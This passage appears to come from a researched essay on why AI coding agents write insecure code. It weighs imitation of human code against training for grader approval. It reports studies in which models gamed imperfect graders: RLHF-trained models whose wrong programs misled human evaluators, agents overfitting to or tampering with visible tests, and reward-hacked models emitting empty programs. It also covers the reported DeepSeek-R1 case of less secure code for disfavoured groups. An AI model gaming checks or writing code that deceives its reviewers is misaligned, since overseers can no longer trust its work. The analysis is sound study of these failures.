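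Stating a purpose may be enough to get models to meet some of the requirements it implies. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) compared ways of reducing flaws in applications that agents build from scratch. The two most effective were asking for "production-ready" software and using agent software hardened for security, though neither removed the problem. If the phrase itself produced the improvement, models already associate real use with a need for protection and treat a request that states no purpose as less serious.

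### When a throwaway script is a fair exception

Leaving out security that nobody asked for serves the requester when the program handles only input they control, holds no passwords or private data, and will not run where others can reach it. For example, a person who wants to rename 300 holiday photos on their own laptop does not need a defence against attackers, and code that included one would take longer to read and could break in more ways. The unnecessary login packages in Andročec's experiment show what happens when an agent applies every precaution everywhere.

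Small scripts often don't meet these conditions. Of the three office tasks in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, sorting files comes closest. The script that collects prices reads pages that somebody else controls, and the one that sends emails needs a list of addresses and probably a password. People also keep using programs after their first purpose has passed. Deng and colleagues collected 8,695 web applications that agents had written almost entirely, and 984 of them were running on the public internet. The researchers audited 200 of these and found at least one vulnerability in 91%. One belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

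The exception cannot explain the results on SusVibes or in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Nearly all of those tasks come from real software in which somebody had already considered the flaw serious enough to repair. An agent asked to write a password check for Django can see from the surrounding files that it is not working on a throwaway script.

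## Whether models copy the insecurity of human code

Reminding a model about security removes fewer flaws than we would expect if the main cause were that requests don't mention security. The model could be producing many of the remaining flaws by imitating human code. If so, those flaws would not be evidence that it aims at anyone's approval.

In the simplest version of this explanation, a flaw appears in the model's output as often as it appears in similar code in the training data. What counts as similar depends partly on the code already in the file. As an invented example, suppose half of all projects come from careless programmers, who paste values into 60% of their queries, and half from careful ones, who do so in 10%. Before the model has seen any of the file's queries, the best estimate of the chance that the next one has a pasted-in value is 35%. If the file already contains one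 such query, the probability that its author is careless rises to six in seven, and the estimate rises to about 53%. If the file instead contains one query with placeholders, the estimate falls to about 25%. An accurate predictor therefore writes worse code after bad code, even when it is able to write better, because good code is then a less likely continuation.

### The Codex appendices

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) first stated this view clearly in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. They trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. In an appendix on alignment, they wrote that Codex was better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. They predicted that it would complete insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could write better code.

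Since it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, they proposed a test that avoids the question. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of A. One way to show this is to get A out of it by rewording the prompt, by a little extra training, or by some other technique that draws out an ability without adding one.
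2. The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model that fails the first condition is only incompetent. In the clinic's case, A is the search with placeholders and B is the search with the surname pasted in.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to ordinary bugs. They used 158 short programming problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to 30 of them. Before each problem, they showed Codex three other problems with correct solutions, three with wrong solutions, or none. The examples were separate functions, so their bugs did not prevent Codex from solving the new problem. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

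Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy examples, and the instruction helped only a little. The gap also grew with model size. Lack of skill should matter less as models improve, but a larger model also predicts better, so it should be better at detecting what kind of code it is continuing.

One objection is that the buggy examples merely confused the models. If such code was unlike anything in training, Codex may have lost the ability to answer well, which would be a failure of robustness rather than alignment. Chen and colleagues replied that public code contains plenty of poor code, and that they had chosen common bugs, such as loops that stop one step early. Code with these bugs compiles and often runs without an error but gives a wrong answer. Their reply is reasonable, although three wrong solutions in a row may be rarer in public code than any one of the bugs. Their case for the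 second condition is weaker, because they assumed without checking that further training could easily teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

The test also doesn't show why a model is misaligned, since a model that aimed at approval could meet both conditions. Imitation is the natural explanation for these models because they had learned only from existing text. Chen and colleagues treated approval as a separate, later danger. They suggested RLHF as a possible remedy but warned that a very capable model trained on user approval might write harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection.

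In another appendix, Chen and colleagues gave Codex five prompts that asked for encryption code and collected about 30,000 answers. They counted an answer as clearly insecure if it created an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used AES in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Models often made these choices, with no clear trend across a tenfold range of sizes. Chen and colleagues took the lack of a trend as a sign of an alignment problem. Imitation would also produce this result, because better prediction brings a model closer to the rate of insecure choices in its training data, not below it. But five prompts about two settings are weak evidence. The models in Veracode's recent tests usually chose safe cryptographic algorithms, so models seem to make these insecure choices less often now.

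### Buggy beginnings and larger models

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a much larger drop when the bug was in the program the model had to finish. They took correct solutions, reversed one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for instance) and cut each program off somewhere after the change. CodeGen-2B, a model with two billion parameters, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the correct beginning and 3.1% when it continued the altered one. With no beginning, it passed 9.3% of the time.

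The fall from 54.9% to 3.1% exaggerates the effect of imitation, because the model could only add code after the bug and some of the altered beginnings are hard for anyone to complete correctly. The comparison with 9.3% is more informative, since the model would have done better by ignoring the programmer's code. In the Codex experiment, a correct answer was always available, so the smaller drop there is better evidence of imitation.

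McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models also do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. They sorted the winning tasks into four groups by likely cause, one of which was imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data. Only one winning task, a logic puzzle, fell into that group, and none of the 11 involved writing code. On several tasks the trend reversed in still larger models, so a gap that grew among the small models of 2021 may not have kept growing.

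Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped the names of standard Python functions and asked models to continue the program. The models failed to adapt to the swap, and some became more confident in their wrong answers as they got larger. In both this experiment and the Codex one, the larger models moved towards the continuation that human code makes likely, although here they relied too little on the code in the prompt and Codex relied on it too much. The difference arises because programmers often write several buggy functions in one file but almost never swap the names of standard functions.

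### Agents that read the project first

Most of these models had learned only by predicting text. Developers now typically add preference training and reinforcement learning on tests, and an agent chooses which files to read before it writes code. The argument that a model imitates human code because it was trained only on prediction no longer applies, so the question is whether current agents still copy insecure code.

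Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of other code in the project. For one set of tasks, they removed code that had once contained a memory flaw from five large C and C++ projects and had the agent write the missing piece. They prepared two versions of code elsewhere in the project that did a similar job, one with the relevant safety check and one without. They then tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

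All five agents produced secure solutions less often when the similar code lacked the check. The share of secure solutions fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The researchers used only 20 pairs of tasks, selected because similar code existed, so the average is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary work. They also counted a solution as working if the project compiled, which is a weak test. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain an effect of this size in every agent.

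The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the other code. In a second set of 96 tasks, they wrote a new web application next to unrelated, finished applications. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of working, secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single bad example. The researchers built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and controlled which parts of each project the model saw. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained similar code with the same weakness, and the researchers added one piece of that code to the model's context. The share of answers that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the model could still see code showing the correct defence. Adding irrelevant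 code of the same length raised the share by only 0.6 points.

One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library whose function for reading GIF files crashed on an image of zero width. The library's function for reading Targa files rejected such images. When given the Targa function, GPT-5.4 copied the check and wrote secure code in every run. When given any of four other selections of code that lacked the check, it wrote code that worked but was vulnerable to the attack every time.

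However, copying from nearby code explains only a minority of the flaws. Of the working but vulnerable programs in the main experiment, 19% closely resembled an insecure example that the model had seen. A manual check confirmed only 72% of the automatic labels for resemblance, and two programs can resemble each other without copying. When the models saw only the file they were editing, 44.3% of their answers were still working but vulnerable. If imitation explains most of those, the models must have learned the insecure patterns in training.

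### Following a convention

Agents may copy nearby code for reasons other than predicting what comes next. A new employee at a software company also looks at how colleagues have solved similar problems, because consistent code is easier to maintain. Existing code also provides evidence about the project. If three similar functions don't check the length of their input, an earlier step may already have checked it. A reviewer will probably accept code that looks like the rest of the project, so a model that aims at approval would also have reason to copy.

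Sun and colleagues found some signs that the agents were following conventions. When they told the agents to match the project's style, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32. In the web applications, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to match its style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, whether it was secure or not.

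They also found that when the neighbouring applications contained only flaws that could not occur in the new one, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction. The flaws that spread were mostly of the same type as those in the existing code. This looks more like the agents using specific code as a template than inferring a careless author and writing carelessly. Programmers who paste values into queries probably store passwords badly too, so an agent that inferred such an author from the first flaw should become more likely to write the second. However, a weak general effect could have escaped notice.

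Afterwards the researchers asked three of the agents why they had written their vulnerable C and C++ code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed another place in the project with a similar flaw. A model's later explanation may not describe what produced the code, but the experiment had already shown that the other code made a difference. When separately asked to review the same code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Many of these flaws therefore meet much of the Codex paper's test for misalignment, because the agents could usually recognise the problem and similar agents wrote secure code for the same task when the surrounding code was better.

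### Cleaner training data

If models learn insecure habits from public code, training them on safer code should weaken those habits. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the insecurity to pretraining data and argues that it is hard to remove with later training, but does not test this claim with an experiment of its own.

The most direct experiment is to train two models that differ only in their data. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Manar H., 2025) trained one model on a collection of Python functions and another on only those in which a scanner had found no vulnerability, then compared the correctness and security of the two models' code. It concluded that secure training data matters for the reliability of coding assistants. But a scanner can remove only the flaws it detects. The second model could still learn the others, and a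 test that relied on a similar scanner would miss them too.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers give a finished model some extra training instead. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) trained four models on examples of secure code. The total severity score for weaknesses in the models' output fell by 76% to 83%. This supports the imitation explanation less than the size of the drop suggests, because the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten exercises used in the test, and the models may have learned those solutions rather than how to program more safely.

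In the same study, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues showed models an insecure example and told them not to write code like it. This reduced severity the least of all the methods, by 9% to 34%, while a checklist of security practices reduced it by 40% to 50%. In JavaScript, the number of programs with a weakness rose slightly on average. The researchers suggest that the insecure example may have reinforced the pattern it was meant to discourage. This would fit the Codex result, where an instruction to write correct code did little to offset the buggy examples. But the checklist also contained more advice, which could explain much of the difference.

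### The flaws that survive review

Programmers and their reviewers fix the flaws they notice before they publish code, so the flaws left in public code are disproportionately ones that people miss. A model that merely imitated this code would also produce many flaws that are hard to see. Such flaws therefore don't prove that models aim at approval, though people sometimes argue that they do.

In a hypothetical example, two flaws are equally common in programmers' first drafts, but reviewers catch and repair one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

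| Per 1,000 functions | Easy-to-see flaw | Hard-to-see flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Caught and repaired | 90 | 10 |
| Published with the flaw | 10 | 90 |
| Written by a perfect imitator | 10 | 90 |

The imitator writes the hard-to-see flaw nine times as often as the easy-to-see one, although nobody has rewarded it for pleasing a reader. In general, if a flaw appears in a share *d* of drafts and reviewers catch a share *v* of those cases, it appears in a share *d*(1 − *v*) of published code.

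Real review is patchier than this, because public code includes homework, tutorials and abandoned experiments that only the author read. If reviewers see only a share *r* of the functions, the published rate becomes *d*(1 − *rv*). With half the functions reviewed, the two flaws appear in 55 and 95 functions per 1,000, and the ratio falls from nine to about 1.7. Programmers also write about the flaws they recognise. A model learns that pasting values into a query is a mistake from the Python documentation, which puts "Never do this" above an example, but no such warning exists for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

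No study has measured how strongly review filters the training data, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Veracode's tests, models usually avoided SQL injection, which every security course covers, and usually failed on log injection, which far fewer programmers know about. The filter would produce this pattern, but the models also did badly on cross-site scripting, which is as well known as SQL injection. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues often found passwords written directly into the models' code, a flaw any reader can see. They suggest that the models learned this from public code, where it is common. Many of the passwords were placeholders such as "yourpassword", which tutorials use and readers are meant to replace.

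The filter also depends on who checked the code. Programmers reviewed the published code, and most programmers can spot a query with user input pasted into it. A model that imitates this code would therefore tend to use placeholders in the clinic's search, whereas a model that aimed only at the owner's approval would have no reason to prefer them. For flaws that programmers also miss, such as the timing difference in Django's password check, we would expect insecure code from both kinds of model. A high share of hard-to-see flaws would therefore favour the approval explanation only if it exceeded the share in the human code the model learned from.

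## Whether training for approval leaves flaws that graders miss

Training that rewards accepted code could raise the share of hard-to-see flaws above the level in human code. A model writes several programs for a request, a person or a set of tests judges them, and training makes programs like the accepted ones more likely. This can produce insecure code even if nobody wants any, as long as the grader misses some flaws and safe versions fail slightly more often for other reasons.

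### When a safe version earns less

In the clinic's patient search, let *v* be the visibility of the SQL injection flaw to the grader, and let *P* be the reward the model loses if the grader notices it. The safe version carries a risk too, because a defence can break something. A model that uses placeholders might supply the doctor and the surname in the wrong order, and the search would then find nobody. Let *k* be the chance of such a mistake and *Q* the reward it costs. If the two versions are otherwise equally good, training favours the safe one only if

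*v* × *P* > *k* × *Q*.

Suppose a noticed flaw and a broken search carry equal penalties, and the defence breaks the search 5% of the time. If the grader notices the flaw 60% of the time, the unsafe version loses far more on average (0.60 against 0.05), and training favours placeholders. If the grader notices it 2% of the time, the unsafe version loses less (0.02 against 0.05), and training favours pasting the surname into the query, unless the penalty for a noticed flaw is more than 2.5 times the penalty for a broken search. The formula does not include the harm an attacker could do with the patients' records.

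A small difference in reward can have a large effect over many rounds of training. Suppose the model starts by writing each version half the time, and each round multiplies the odds of a version by the share of its programs that the grader accepts.

| Chance the grader notices the flaw | Unsafe version accepted | Safe version accepted | Safe share after 5 rounds | Safe share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
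| 60% | 40% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 98% | 95% | 46% | 4% |

Real training algorithms do not follow this rule exactly. They also need attempts that differ from one another. If every attempt at a task has the same flaw, as Rahman and colleagues often found, there is no safe version to reinforce. If the grader never notices the flaw and adding the defence never breaks the code, neither the safe version nor the flawed one has an advantage, so the model keeps whatever habit it learned by imitation.

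Graders also reject safe code by mistake. If they do so with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*v* − *f*) × *P* > *k* × *Q*. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for several automatic graders, using CWEval security tests whose correct verdicts were known.

| Grader | Notices a real flaw (*v*) | Rejects safe code (*f*) | Difference |
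|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a scanner | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the code | 73% | 37% | 36 points |
| Fixed rules applied to a record of the attack | 97% | 2% | 95 points |

If the chance of breakage is 5% and the penalties are equal, all four would favour safe code on average. But a scanner that has no rule for a particular flaw will never detect it, however well it detects others. The last row also assumes that somebody has already found an attack to try.

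### Habits and adaptation

A model can come out of this training with no internal representation of the grader. If the tests never penalized queries with user input pasted into them, the model may simply have learned to write them. This habit would come from what the grader missed, but it wouldn't depend on who checks the code later. The model would write such a query for the clinic's owner, a security engineer, or someone who says a scanner will check the code before release.

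A different model might infer from the request who or what will check the code, and avoid only the flaws that checker can detect. Only a model that adapts in this way aims at approval in the strong sense.

An unsafe coding habit and a learned representation of the grader call for different remedies. Adding a crafted surname to the training tests should remove the habit. A model that represents its grader might pass the new test and still write unsafe code wherever it predicts a weaker check. Training under a single kind of grader is unlikely to produce this ability, because telling graders apart brings no extra reward. The ability would be more useful if graders varied and the requests contained clues about them.

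### Wrong programs that evaluators approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against an imperfect grader makes errors harder for people to catch. For the programming part of the study, they first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to imitate correct solutions. The problems came from APPS, a set of difficult programming exercises with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

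The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a model of human judgement. In a pilot study, they found that people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest APPS tests, meaning the two that the original model's attempts passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

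Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each program.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
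| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first row covers problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' approval rate for these wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Across all problems, approval rose by 14.3 points, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Reduced effort does not explain the increase, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on those programs, but with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

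The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. The original model's program checked the notes of the two previous customers even when there were none, and the evaluator easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program avoided this mistake and passed five of the evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong.

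The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

### How much the experiment supports

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for passing every APPS test, and had people judge programs for 160 of the 250 problems. The programs were correct more often after training, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose much less than in the original training. This suggests that the weak tests, rather than reinforcement learning in general, were the main cause of the harm.

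The model could have produced this result without representing its evaluators. Training against two simple tests removes wrong programs that fail simple tests and leaves those that pass, so people who write similar tests will approve more of the wrong programs that remain. Nobody read the model's code during this training, so it can't have learned to write confusing code because that fooled readers. The code probably became less readable as a side effect, perhaps because the model added special cases until the tests passed.

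Wen and colleagues also trained probes to detect deception from the model's activations. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but here it did little better than guessing. This result fits a learned habit better than a hidden plan, though a probe can also fail because it detects the wrong pattern.

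The programming experiment was only loosely "RLHF", because its reward came from tests. In a second part of the study, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model based on people's choices between chatbot answers. The share of wrong answers that readers approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. This experiment gives better evidence about human approval, but little about code.

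The errors in the programming study were mistakes in puzzle solutions, not vulnerabilities. They came from a model that is now old, and the evaluators had ten minutes to judge difficult problems. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors. A vulnerability such as the pasted-in query can also pass functional tests even if training did nothing to make it harder to detect, so it can persist if training simply fails to discourage it or slightly favors it.

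### Tests that the model can see

Agents can often read some of the tests for a task before they write the code. They can then fit their code to those tests, even if nobody used the tests to train them.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the models none, about half or all of the tests, and sometimes told the models not to use them. A task counted as solved only if the program passed every test, including any the model had not seen.

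| Tests in the request | Tasks solved on the first attempt (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5–24.4% |
| About half | 29.1–42.6% |
| About half, with an instruction not to use them | 27.0–40.5% |
| All | 37.2–54.7% |
| All, with an instruction not to use them | 37.8–56.8% |

Most of this gain does not look like cheating. The requests were short, and the tests supplied missing details, such as the exact form of an answer. A model that saw half the tests also did much better on the whole set, so much of what it learned applied to the tests it had not seen. Seeing the other half raised scores by another 8 to 12 points.

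More surprisingly, telling the models not to use the tests changed how some of them wrote their code but had little effect on how many tasks they solved. This counts against the idea that models aim strictly at following instructions, at least for these small models, though people who had read the tests would also struggle to forget them. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so the experiment shows that a visible check can influence code, but not that it makes code less secure.

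*The Verification Horizon* (2026) used an automated review to look for coding agents fitting their code to visible tests during training, after developers had closed many of the loopholes in the training environment. The agents overfitted in this way in 30% of runs and tampered with the tests in 3.7%. Runs with overfitting succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with about 60% overall. Overfitting may not have helped, or agents may have resorted to it mainly on tasks they were already failing.

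Wrong code can earn a reward when tests are incomplete. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of training tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks checked accepted at least one wrong solution. More training does not average out this error, because the same wrong program earns the reward every time.

Repairing the tests during training can prevent much of this exploitation. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran 20 controlled experiments in which they fixed a task's tests after an agent had exploited them. The cumulative rate of exploitation fell from 36.9% to 0.06%. On tasks outside the training set, the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The researchers let runs that had exposed a loophole keep their reward, because a penalty could teach agents to hide their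 exploits. That concern assumes an agent can adapt to what its grader detects, but the improvement could come from a change of habit alone.

### Flaw rates before and after training

The most direct security evidence comes from an experiment that trained models on functional tests alone. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of database tasks in which careless code allows SQL injection. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on these tasks with different rewards, then measured on 85 other tasks how often the code worked and how often their own static analysis found no flaw.

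| Model size and reward | Working code | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before training | 41.2% | 54.1% | 20.0% |
| Functional tests only | 77.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 60.0% | 45.9% | 27.1% |
| Functional tests only | 85.9% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
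| Functional tests and static analysis | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Before training, the largest model wrote working code for 55 tasks, and the analysis found no flaw in 50 of those programs. After training on functional tests alone, it wrote working code for 74 tasks, but only three of those programs were free of flaws. The model had usually written safe queries before, so a lack of ability can't explain the change. Simple imitation of published code can't explain it either, because the change happened during reinforcement learning.

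The reward model above offers one explanation. The functional tests did not penalise pasted-in queries, and placeholders may have been slightly more likely to cause an error. This is a guess, because Yao and colleagues did not measure how often placeholders broke a query. The model may instead have found one style of query that passed the tests and used it everywhere, even though the safe style was no less reliable.

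The effect was smaller on a second set of tasks that covered many types of flaw. There, training on functional tests lowered the share of programs without a detected flaw from 39.0% to 34.8% for the largest model, and from 36.0% to 14.0% for the smallest. The share of programs that both worked and had no detected flaw still rose, because many more programs worked. A company that looked only at this combined share could conclude that training had improved security.

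A reward for security alone doesn't measure whether the code works. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only by the static analysis learned to return empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the same result in PurpCode, another project that trained models with a security reward.

The perfect score in the last row of the table should also be read with caution, because the reward and the grade came from the same static analysis. Le and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with several security rewards, each averaged with functional tests, then scored the code on tests that were not part of any reward.

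| Source of the security reward | Working and secure, 3 billion parameters | Working and secure, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis by Yao and colleagues | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score code security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks run on the code | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model's reward rose during training. But when the smaller model's security reward came from static analysis or the scoring model, its results on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to score well with the grader without removing the flaws. Le and colleagues designed the method that runs attacks, so they had an interest in its success, but their comparison is more convincing because it relies on independent tests rather than scores from the grader used in training.

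Something similar happened without any training when GPT-5.4-mini revised its code over five rounds of feedback. When a language model judged the code, the share of programs it called secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed the hidden functional and security tests did not change. The model may have been writing code to please the judge, or it may have been responding honestly to bad advice, since the language models that Le and colleagues tested as judges wrongly rejected between 37% and 51% of safe code.

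Training without a security reward doesn't always make code less secure. When Wu, Du and colleagues removed the security reward in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), 48.1% of the model's code was secure after training, compared with 47.6% before. The remaining reward did not depend on functional tests and encouraged code that resembled the model's earlier answers, so insecure code had no clear advantage. The choice of training examples also matters. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports that the secure share of CodeLlama-7B's output rose from 47.6% to 69.8% after training on examples of secure code, with no grader involved.

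These experiments used small models and automatic graders, so they don't show how training on human preferences affects the rate of vulnerabilities. Comparing successive commercial models doesn't show this either. Yan and colleagues found higher vulnerability rates in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in Llama 3 models than in the older CodeLlama. But they compared only eight models, and they warn that newer models differ from older ones in both their training data and their later training.

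## Whether flaws depend on who asks and whether models disclose them

A model with a bad habit should write the same flaws for everyone, while one that adapts to whoever checks its work should write safer code for a security engineer than for the clinic's owner. Whether a model mentions the flaws it leaves in can also indicate how it treats the requester. Researchers have tested how models treat different requesters and how often models give warnings, but seldom to test these explanations.

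### A control system in Tibet

The best-known test comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports on DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. Each request began with the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and in most versions the researchers added a purpose, a place or a group, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The additions were irrelevant to the tasks.

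The researchers ran each of the 121 versions of the instruction five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A language model then scored the security of each answer. A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model's verdicts on which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate.

CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable when nothing was added to the instruction, and 27.2% were vulnerable when the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reports significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, but it gives no rates for either.

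Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had selected its most striking results. The 27.2% figure is for one specific combination, Tibet with the control system, and CrowdStrike's report gives no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system. Uren assumed the missing results were less bad.

Some arithmetic supports his suspicion. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. For a single version, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 additions, so even if none had any effect, we would expect three or four to differ from the baseline by that much.

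The choice of baseline also matters, because a request for a control system in Tibet should be compared with the same request without a location. The Washington Post had reported on CrowdStrike's tests two months earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats the Post's figure of 22.8% for a control system alone. If that figure comes from the same runs, which neither account confirms, it represents 57 flawed answers out of 250, and mentioning Tibet added 11 more. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

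The Post reported the highest rate of flaws, 42.1% of answers, when the control system was for the Islamic State. That figure is harder to dismiss, but DeepSeek refused 61% of the requests for that group, so the answers it did give may cover a different mix of tasks.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application, using a request with several of the sensitive terms. The model built a working site for a Uyghur group, with a sign-up form and a page for managing users. But the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the management page and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every resulting site had severe flaws. 35% of them stored passwords with weak protection or none. CrowdStrike reports that sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, but does not say how many sites of either kind it generated.

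### Five explanations for the DeepSeek result

Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* lists three explanations that a CrowdStrike executive and other experts gave the Post:

- The model may be sabotaging the code because the Chinese government directed it.
- The training data may contain worse code from Tibet or Xinjiang than from the United States.
- The model may have inferred, without any instruction, that a rebellious region should get flawed code.

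CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests a fourth explanation, that training in the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate these names with bad things, and that this association spread to its code.

A fifth possible explanation is distraction. In some runs, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning turned from the code to whether helping the Falun Gong was against policy. A longer prompt alone can't explain the flaws, because Tom's Hardware reports that the most secure code was for American clients, and "based in the USA" is as irrelevant to the task as "based in Tibet". But an unusual or sensitive detail could distract a model more than an ordinary one.

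None of the five involves the requester's ability to check the code. A bank in Tibet has as much reason to scan its software as a bank in Ohio. If the effect is real, it shows that a fact about the user can change how secure the code is, and a model that adapted its code to whoever checks it would need to respond to such facts. But the hypothesis that models aim at approval doesn't predict that these users would get the worst code.

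### Eighteen imaginary developers

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, varied ordinary personal details instead of political ones. They told both Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B that the developer they were assisting was from Brazil, India or Spain, was a woman, a man or non-binary, and had one or seven years of experience. Each model received 1,055 programming puzzles in 19 versions, one for each of the 18 personas and one with no persona.

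The models' responses clearly reflected the details about the developer. Gemini mentioned the developer's experience in 53% of its responses, counting both reasoning and final answers, and often opened with a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste".

Security issues showed no pattern across personas. A scanner reported 40 issues in about 20,000 programs from Gemini, all low severity, and 916 in about 16,000 programs from GPT-OSS-120B, all but eight low severity. GPT-OSS-120B's totals ranged from 34 to 71 issues per persona, with 48 for the neutral request.

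This is weak evidence that models treat everyone alike, because the tasks gave them little opportunity to do otherwise. The puzzles came from programming contests, where a typical program reads some numbers and prints an answer, with no database to attack or passwords to protect. The Gemini results included only about two minor findings per persona, so they could have revealed only a very large difference.

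Of the personas' details, experience is the closest to the ability to check code, and it did affect Gemini's scores on a 100-point index of how easy code is to maintain. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 for the neutral request, between 71 and 74 for the senior personas, and between 65 and 71 for the junior ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed no such difference. Gupta and colleagues warn that comments in the developer's own language may have distorted the index, so the programs written for junior personas may not be harder to maintain. In any case, a developer with one year of experience can read code, and the difference in ability to check it is much smaller between developers with one and seven years of experience than between the clinic's owner and a security engineer.

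### Requests that sound inexpert

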